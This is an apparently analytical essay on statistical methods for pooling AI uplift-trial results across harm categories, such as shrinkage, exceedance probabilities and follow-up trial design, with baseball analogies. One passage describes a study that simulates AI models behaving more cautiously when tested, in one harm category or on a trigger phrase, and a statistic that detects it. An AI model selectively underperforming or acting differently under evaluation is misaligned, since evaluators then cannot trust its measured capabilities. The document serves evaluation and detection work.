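The cuts reduced the odds by a factor of 2.2, or by 0.8 on the log scale. An evaluator who knew about them would have reason to expect this AI model to do worse in cyber than its general ability suggests, which is enough to break exchangeability. Moonshot's figures cover only hacking, so the size of the reduction in other harm categories is unknown.

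Both sides can use this example. The released model's odds were still 8.5 times those of K3, so general training outweighed the safeguard, which supports the argument from shared ability. But two kinds of programming improved by very different amounts in the same training run. On Moonshot's test of long coding projects, the score rose only from 56% to 61%, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in difficulty and measure the AI model working alone.

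Safeguards in some categories can also distort the estimates for the rest. Suppose a developer protects biological, chemical, radiological and fraud tasks, but not cyber tasks, and this lowers the log odds ratio in each protected category by 0.8. The average over the five equally weighted categories falls by 0.64. With τ at 1, a little over half of that fall passes into the cyber estimate, so the pooled cyber odds ratio drops by 28% even though the AI model is as good at hacking as before. If the developer had protected only one category, the average would have fallen by 0.16, and the distortion elsewhere would be slight.

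Gupta and colleagues report that, after the trial found radiological uplift, the team added training data aimed at it and updated the content filter, and a repeat test no longer exceeded the thresholds. The original radiological result therefore comes from a version of the AI model that the public never received. An evaluator who pooled it with later results from other categories would be combining data from two versions of the model.

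An overall safety score may not reveal a change in one category. To imitate an AI model that behaves better when it knows it is being tested, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible on HarmBench. The instruction applied to every request, only to the harm category where the model was weakest, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase. Caution on every request raised the estimated ability by a median of 1.69 on the log-odds scale, while the two narrower versions raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35.

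The pattern of answers was more revealing. A model with a single level of ability is unlikely to refuse difficult requests in one category and accept easy ones elsewhere. A statistic that measures this flagged 90% of the runs where caution applied to one category, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It used 196 automated prompts and needed no undisturbed results from the same model. Evaluators could run a similar check before a human trial to see whether one category differs from the rest, but the check would only cover refusals.

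### Eight sets of biology tasks

Differences between harms would matter less to the choice of method if effects within each harm were nearly constant, but in biology they vary. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with or without AI models. The overall odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to 3.5 times.

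The assisted novices did better on seven of the eight sets. The results for individual sets varied widely, as these examples show:

| Task | Control score | Assisted score | Approximate odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 17.5 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 6.1 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.8 |

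The odds ratios treat average scores as success rates, so they are only rough where people could earn partial credit. Some of their range is also noise, because only about 15 people did each coding task. The scores on the Fragment task match seven successes among nine assisted participants and one among six controls. If those were the counts, the 95% interval for the odds ratio would run from 1.2 to about 250. On another ABC-Bench task, nobody in either arm scored any points.

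The result for Long-Form Virology probably reflects a real difference in design. Both arms received the scientific paper on which the task was based. Zhang and colleagues think participants therefore had to read more than search, which left less for the AI models to contribute. Uplift can therefore disappear within one field when the control arm has better resources. Cyber and chemistry are likely to differ in the same way, because good public instructions are easier to find for some harms than for others. The team also left a required section out of the instructions to participants, which makes this result harder to interpret.

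The AI models' own ability also did not determine how well the novices did. On a molecular biology test, standalone models scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. On the pathogen test, both scored 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the novices scored 28% and the best standalone model scored 21%. Novices matched or exceeded the models' scores on some tasks but scored only about half as high on others. Refusals do not seem to explain this variation, since about 90% of assisted participants gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards.

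The eight sets are also less independent than eight separate trials would be. The same ten people, none with scientific training, answered the questions in six of the sets, switching between the arms, so one able person could affect six results. A group of 47 people with technical backgrounds did the other two sets, the coding and the long virology task.

The effect is much smaller in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a pooled risk ratio of 1.32 for completing the core physical tasks. This isn't directly comparable with the computer-based figure of 4.16, which is an odds ratio for correct answers. The laboratory trial's average odds ratio, a fairer comparison, is roughly 1.4 (about 0.8 to 2.4). The computer-based odds ratio is about three times as large (95% interval roughly 1.4 to 6 times), so the difference is unlikely to be due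 to chance.

Treating these two averages as draws from one distribution gives a τ of about 0.7 within biology. With only two values, the interval for τ runs from 0.2 to about 25, and the studies also differed in their participants and safeguards. In the five-category example, each category has a single task, so its result reflects both the harm and the particular task. If τ is 0.7 across tasks within one field, it should be at least that large across the five categories, unless the evaluator chooses very similar kinds of task. At τ = 0.7, partial pooling gives a cyber odds ratio of just over 3, compared with 1.9 under complete pooling.

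### Borrowing from an earlier AI model

An evaluator who distrusts comparisons between harms might instead borrow results from the previous AI model in the same category, though these can quickly become misleading. In cyber, for example, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which AI models try to break into a simulated company network without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successors succeeded in every completed run (11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

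Suppose the older AI model failed all 12 of its runs, and the evaluator starts with a uniform prior on the new model's success rate. If the new model succeeds in three out of three runs, its estimated success rate is 80% without borrowing from the older model. Counting the old failures at half weight, as a power prior would, lowers the estimate to 36%, and counting them fully lowers it to 24%. Even after 12 successes in 12 runs, the estimate would be 65% with half weight and 50% with full weight.

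Expert judgement would not have been a safe substitute. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer". The test measures what AI models can do alone with their cyber safeguards disabled, so it does not measure human uplift. But if an AI model can complete an attack by itself, a trial of its predecessor is weak evidence of how much the newer model would help a novice.

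### When to leave a category out

Opt-out models such as EXNEX can separate an unusual category after the fact, but trials of ten people per arm rarely give them enough evidence to do so. An evaluator who already knows of an important difference should write it into the trial plan. Borrowing is unjustified in these cases, unless the analysis adjusts for the difference using outside data:

- The developer has filtered training data, added refusals or installed a classifier for one category and not for the others, and the trial tests the AI model with that protection in place.
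- The AI model can finish the proxy task alone in one category, while in another a person has to do skilled physical work.
- The trials measure different things, such as completed laboratory work in one category and expert ratings of written plans in another.
- Controls in one category receive a key resource that controls elsewhere have to find for themselves, or the participants in one category are much more experienced.
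- The older results come from an AI model that failed automated tests which the new one passes.

Cyber and laboratory biology will usually meet the second condition, and often the third. Borrowing is easier to justify between written planning tasks in chemistry and biology that have similar participants, the same safeguards and a common rubric. Even then, the evaluator has no good estimate of τ.

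Researchers would have to test several AI models in several categories to tell a lasting difference between categories (*c*) from a peculiarity of one model (*e*). A lasting difference would carry over to the next model, so an evaluator could subtract it before pooling. If most of the spread comes from *e*, evaluators cannot get the adjustment from old trials. Hardy and colleagues note more generally that a hierarchical prior will produce an estimate for a poorly supported comparison but cannot supply the missing evidence.

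One suitable design would test four AI models in five categories, with four tasks per category and 40 people per arm. The models could share one control arm for each task, so each task would need 200 people and the whole study 4,000 if each person did one task. That is nearly eight times as many as Gupta and colleagues recruited. Even with exact results, the interval for the standard deviation of *e* would run from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the true value. The interval for *c* would be much wider because the study would include only five categories.

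Researchers could use the same data to test borrowing directly. They could leave out one category at a time, predict its effect from the other four, and compare the prediction with the result of that category's own trial. They could also draw ten people per arm at random from the full data and check whether pooled or separate estimates from these small samples came closer to the full results in each category. If pooling was more accurate on average but less accurate in the same category for every AI model, researchers should not use the other categories to estimate that one.

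Some useful work would take much less effort. Gupta and colleagues could publish anonymised scores for each plan, which would let others estimate how much uplift differed among four categories for one AI model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have already released their item-level answers, so anyone could sort the questions by type of harm and measure how much refusal varies between harms within each AI model. That would help with pooling attack success rates. Developers who filter training data could also report results for models trained with and without the filter in the categories they did not target.

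## Does shrinkage hide the one dangerous category?

Pooling lowers the odds ratio for cyber from 9.3 to 4.0 at τ = 1 and to 2.5 at τ = 0.5. An evaluator may object to this even if they think harms are alike enough to inform one another. Shrinkage lowers the average error over all categories, but the decision to restrict a model often depends on the largest effect, and a better estimate for fraud doesn't make up for a missed danger in cyber. Pooling hides some dangers but also prevents false alarms, so the evaluator has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

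### Clemente's batting average

Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente among their 18 baseball players because they wanted an extreme case, and he was an exceptionally good hitter. He got a hit in 40% of his first 45 at-bats. The James–Stein method shrank this to 29%, but he got a hit in 34.6% of his at-bats over the rest of the season. In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Efron (2010) named this the Clemente problem, in which a method with a low total error can still do badly on unusual cases.

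Clemente's own average was .054 too high and the shrunken estimate was .056 too low. These errors are almost the same size, but only an underestimate can hide a dangerous category. Shrinkage did worse than the player's own average for only two of the other 17 players.

Efron and Morris's remedy, the limited-translation estimator, caps how far any estimate can move from the observed result. With a cap of 0.68 standard errors, Clemente's estimate is .351. Under the James–Stein method, the expected squared error for a single player can be as much as 4.60 times that of his own average. The cap lowers this maximum to 1.52 times and keeps 80% of the expected reduction in total error. In the five-category example, the same cap would keep the cyber odds ratio at 4.6 or above however small τ is, and would not change the other four estimates.

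However, a cap on shrinkage preserves the effects of bad luck as well as talent. Thurman Munson began the season at .178 and then hit .316. Every method did worse on him than on anyone else, and the cap increased his error from 1.08 standard errors to 1.49. After 45 turns at bat, no one could have told from the numbers alone that Clemente's start was mostly skill and Munson's mostly luck.

Pericchi and Pérez (2011, *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*) trace the problem to the combination of squared error and a normal distribution for the true effects. Together these move every equally precise result the same fraction of the way to the centre. A larger τ would weaken the pull on every result, including the unexceptional ones. Pericchi and Pérez suggest distributions with heavier tails, which treat extreme effects as more plausible. A double exponential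 distribution limits the pull, while with a Cauchy distribution the pull fades away as a result gets farther from the rest.

However, heavy tails would not protect the cyber estimate from shrinkage. With the centre held at 0.64 and a Cauchy distribution that has the same quartiles as the normal one at τ = 1, the cyber odds ratio is still 4.0, because the result is noisy and only about 1.6 log units from the centre.

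### Too few categories above the threshold

Pooled estimates are also misleading as a set. Each is a posterior mean, the average of the values that remain plausible after the trial, and posterior means are less spread out than the true effects. Louis proved this for normal models in 1984 and Ghosh generalised it in 1992, as *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) explains. In symbols, where *m*<sub>*j*</sub> is the posterior mean for category *j* and bars denote averages over the *k* categories:

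E[(1/*k*) Σ(θ<sub>*j*</sub> − θ̄)² | data] ≥ (1/*k*) Σ(*m*<sub>*j*</sub> − *m̄*)²

The left side is larger because it includes the remaining uncertainty about each effect, which averaging removes from the right side.

Counting the pooled estimates above a danger level will therefore usually undercount the dangerous categories when that level is well above the average. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 categories with ten people in each arm, and the true odds ratios are centred on 1.9 with τ = 1. About five of the true odds ratios will exceed 10, compared with about 12 of the separate estimates and about one of the pooled estimates.

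The same thing happens with five categories. At τ = 0.5, no pooled odds ratio reaches 3, but the expected number of categories with a true odds ratio above 3 is 1.1. Reusing pooled estimates can make the problem worse. According to *On the importance of avoiding shortcuts in applying cognitive models*, a second analysis based on point estimates from a hierarchical model will underestimate the variation between units. At τ = 1, the five pooled log odds ratios have a standard deviation of only 0.44, so an evaluator who used them to choose τ for the next AI model would shrink its results too much.

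Constrained estimates correct the spread by stretching the posterior means away from their average:

*m̄* + ω(*m*<sub>*j*</sub> − *m̄*)

Here ω² is the expected variance of the true effects, given the data, divided by the variance of the posterior means. At τ = 1 in the five-category example, ω is 1.9 and the cyber odds ratio becomes 8.1. With many categories, the method in effect replaces the weight on each category's own result with the square root of that weight. That would raise cyber's weight from 48% to 69% and give an odds ratio of 5.7.

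Triple-goal estimates aim for reasonable accuracy on the individual effects, their order and their overall distribution. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) builds them as follows:

1. Draw thousands of plausible values for each unit's effect and combine all the draws into one distribution.
2. Rank the units by their expected rank across the draws.
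3. Give each unit the matching quantile of the combined distribution.

With five categories, the quantiles are the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles. Cyber ranks highest, so it gets the 90th percentile, which is an odds ratio of 5.9 at τ = 1.

Lee (2026), in *The Geometry of Informativeness*, compared these methods in simulated education trials with 25 to 100 sites. Posterior means had the lowest average error for individual sites in all 702 settings. Constrained estimates recovered the distribution of effects better in 694 settings, and triple-goal estimates in 688. Each method therefore does well at what it was designed for, at least with 25 sites.

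Neither remedy adds evidence about the cyber category. At τ = 1, the same data and assumptions give an odds ratio of 4.0, 5.9 or 8.1, depending on what the estimates are for. None of these estimates was designed for deciding whether a particular category is above a danger level.

### The leaders usually fall back

Supporters of pooling reply that the highest of several noisy results is usually too high, and the baseball data support this. The four players with the best starts averaged .367 over their first 45 turns at bat and .286 over the rest of the season. The James–Stein predictions for these four averaged .284.

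Selection inflates the largest estimate even when the categories differ. With ten people in each arm and τ = 1, the highest of five separate odds ratios typically overstates that category's true value by a factor of about 2.4. *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean for two-stage drop-the-loser trials* describes a theorem by Hwang showing that, if the true effects come from a normal distribution, shrinking the largest estimate gives a mean squared error no higher than leaving it unchanged.

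This is a strong argument against treating 9.3 as the right figure for cyber. But Hwang's result holds on average over many sets of effects drawn from the assumed distribution. Heavy training on code would be a reason to think cyber doesn't belong in that distribution, just as Clemente's record in earlier seasons set him apart from the other players.

### What a miss costs

A loss function makes the trade-off explicit by assigning a penalty to each kind of mistake. For the baseball data, the threshold here is .300, a traditional mark of a good hitter. Clemente, Munson and a third player, Scott, passed it over the rest of the season. In the table below, the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and either 1 or 9 for a miss.

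| Estimate | Players predicted above .300 | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own average | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 23 |
| Limited translation, cap of 0.68 standard errors | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Limited translation, looser cap | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| James–Stein | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 27 |

The James–Stein estimates tie for the best result when both kinds of mistake count equally, and are the worst when a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm. None of the estimates was above .300. Eighteen players are too few to settle which method is best, and one of the false alarms was a player who hit .298. But the table shows that a method can have a much smaller squared error than the players' own averages and still be worse at finding exceptional cases.

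Comparing estimates with a threshold is not the best way to use a loss function, though. Let *P* be the probability that a category's true effect is above the danger level, and let a miss cost *L* times as much as a false alarm. Adding safeguards has an expected cost of 1 − *P*, and releasing the model without them has an expected cost of *LP*. The developer should therefore add safeguards when:

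*P* > 1/(1 + *L*)

*P* is called an exceedance probability. Ginestet, Best and Richardson (2011), in *Classification Loss Function for Parameter Ensembles in Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, proved the equivalent result for a whole set of effects. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the trigger is 50%, and if a miss is nine times as bad, the trigger is 10%. Kaur derives the same rule for red-team results and considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, which implies a trigger of about 1%.

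The consequences of an error can also differ between categories. A developer might use a 1% trigger for biological weapons and a much higher one for fraud, even if both estimates come from the same hierarchical model.

### The decision on cyber

The next table gives the probability that each true odds ratio exceeds 3, calculated from the normal model with a flat prior on the common centre μ. A flat prior means that the evaluator starts with no view of the average effect.

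| Category | Separate analysis | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Biological | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Chemical | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Radiological | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Fraud | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| At least one category | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.15 |

With a 50% trigger, cyber gets safeguards under separate analysis and at τ = 1, but not at τ = 0.5 or under complete pooling. The decision flips at a τ of about 0.67, where the pooled odds ratio is exactly 3, because half of a normal distribution lies above its mean. An evaluator who checks only whether the pooled estimate exceeds 3 is therefore using a 50% trigger and assuming that a miss is no worse than a false alarm, which few people would accept for weapons.

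With a 10% trigger, every category gets safeguards at every value of τ, including the radiological one, where the same number of people succeeded with and without the model. Shrinkage therefore cannot make a developer this cautious miss the danger in cyber, but the developer also cannot clear any category using trials of ten people per arm.

The table below shows how often each rule would go wrong under two sets of assumed true odds ratios. In the "missed" and "other four" columns, the true odds ratio is 9.3 in cyber and 1 elsewhere. In the last column, it is 1 everywhere. The calculation gives all five trials the same variance, 1.06.

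| Method | Trigger | Cyber danger missed | False alarm in each of the other four | False alarm in each category when none is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | 50% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Pooling, τ = 1 | 50% | 37% | 9% | 4% |
| Pooling, τ = 0.5 | 50% | 74% | 7% | 1% |
| Separate analysis | 10% | 1% | 58% | 58% |
| Pooling, τ = 1 | 10% | 3% | 59% | 45% |
| Pooling, τ = 0.5 | 10% | 17% | 54% | 26% |

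If misses and false alarms are weighted equally and the trigger is 50%, the expected loss when cyber is dangerous is 0.71 for separate analysis and 0.72 for pooling at τ = 1. When nothing is dangerous, it is still 0.71 for separate analysis but only 0.22 for pooling at τ = 1. Moderate pooling is therefore a reasonable tradeoff on this measure, although it more than doubles the chance of missing cyber. Pooling at τ = 0.5 is much riskier because it misses the danger about three times in four. Lowering the trigger to 10% largely fixes this, but it causes false alarms in about half of the harmless categories.

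Evaluators should report exceedance probabilities and upper bounds at several values of τ, next to the separate estimate. For cyber, the 90% upper bound on the true odds ratio is 36 under separate analysis, 11 at τ = 1 and 5.6 at τ = 0.5. Checking whether this bound exceeds 3 is the same as applying a 10% trigger. A reader who sees only the pooled estimate of 2.5 might think cyber is safe, but is less likely to if the report also gives the upper bound of 5.6 and the separate estimate of 9.3.

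The baseball data also support reporting the uncertainty. *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* (Albert, 2024) describes Morris's later analysis of the same players. The pooled intervals were much shorter than the ordinary ones, yet they contained the final averages of all 18 players, while the ordinary intervals contained 17. Pooling made Clemente's estimate too low, but his interval still contained his true ability.

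### The threshold-exceedance framework

Gupta and colleagues use a different kind of rule in their framework for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one that gives a yes or no for each category instead of a probability. Experts score each stage of an attack plan on several measures. A gain on one measure is enough to establish material uplift if, for both new and revised plans, it is large enough and significant after a Bonferroni correction.

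Shrinkage cannot hide a dangerous category here, because the framework analyses each one separately and doesn't average the measures, but the strict conditions still can. The cyber trial in the five-category example would fail the significance test, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.17, even though separate analysis gives a probability of 0.86 that the odds ratio exceeds 3. Under a flat prior, requiring a one-sided *p*-value below 0.01 roughly amounts to requiring 99% certainty that the model helps at all. A developer would choose that rule only if a false alarm were 99 times as bad as a miss.

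The framework also requires a model to make success likely enough, and this requirement also favors avoiding false alarms. Technical experts put the average chance that a biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6%, while experts on terrorist operations put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which kept biology below the 4% threshold, but the average of the two would have exceeded it. Using the lower figure is defensible if both the science and the operation have to succeed, but it also means that one panel's low estimate of attackers' chances can be enough to produce a reassuring result.

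Gupta and colleagues fixed their criteria in advance and distinguished preliminary signals from confirmed findings. Exceedance probabilities would fit that distinction well. A category whose probability passes a low trigger could get temporary safeguards and another trial, and the developer could make the safeguards permanent only if the probability passed a higher trigger.

### Choosing what to test next

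A pooled first round can show where another trial is most likely to change a decision. With a 50% trigger, that category is cyber, because the decision there depends on τ. Suppose the evaluator recruits 20 new people for each arm of the cyber trial and sees the same success rates as before, 14 out of 20 with the model and 4 out of 20 without it. At τ = 0.5, the probability that the odds ratio exceeds 3 rises from 0.39 to 0.78, so the developer would add safeguards at either τ = 0.5 or τ = 1. If the evaluator instead spread the 40 people evenly over the five categories and success rates again stayed the same, the probability for cyber would rise only to 0.44.

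The new participants also provide an estimate free of selection bias, because the evaluator chose cyber before testing them. Their results alone give a one-sided Fisher *p*-value of about 0.002, which needs no correction for the other four categories. The evaluator can then combine both rounds for greater precision. *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean for two-stage drop-the-loser trials* describes an extension of Hwang's theorem to trials that test several treatments and carry only the best into a second stage. Under that extension, shrinking the first-stage result before combining it with the second gives a lower mean squared error than combining them unadjusted.

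With a 10% trigger, the evaluator would learn more from extra data on the categories just above the trigger than from more cyber data, since cyber is already far above it unless τ is close to zero. If the success rates stayed the same and the categories were analyzed separately, about three more people in each arm would bring the radiological probability below 10%, and about eight more would do so for chemistry.

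Targeted recruitment can increase the average error across categories. Lee shows that, for a fixed total number of participants and equally variable outcomes, equal groups minimise the average error across sites when the spread is known. In simulations, the most uneven groups increased the error of posterior means by about 3% and the error in ranking sites by about 8%. An evaluator who has to decide about one category can accept these increases. The greater risk is that the first round missed a danger by chance, just as Munson's first 45 turns at bat understated his ability, so the second round should include some new participants in the categories that looked safe.
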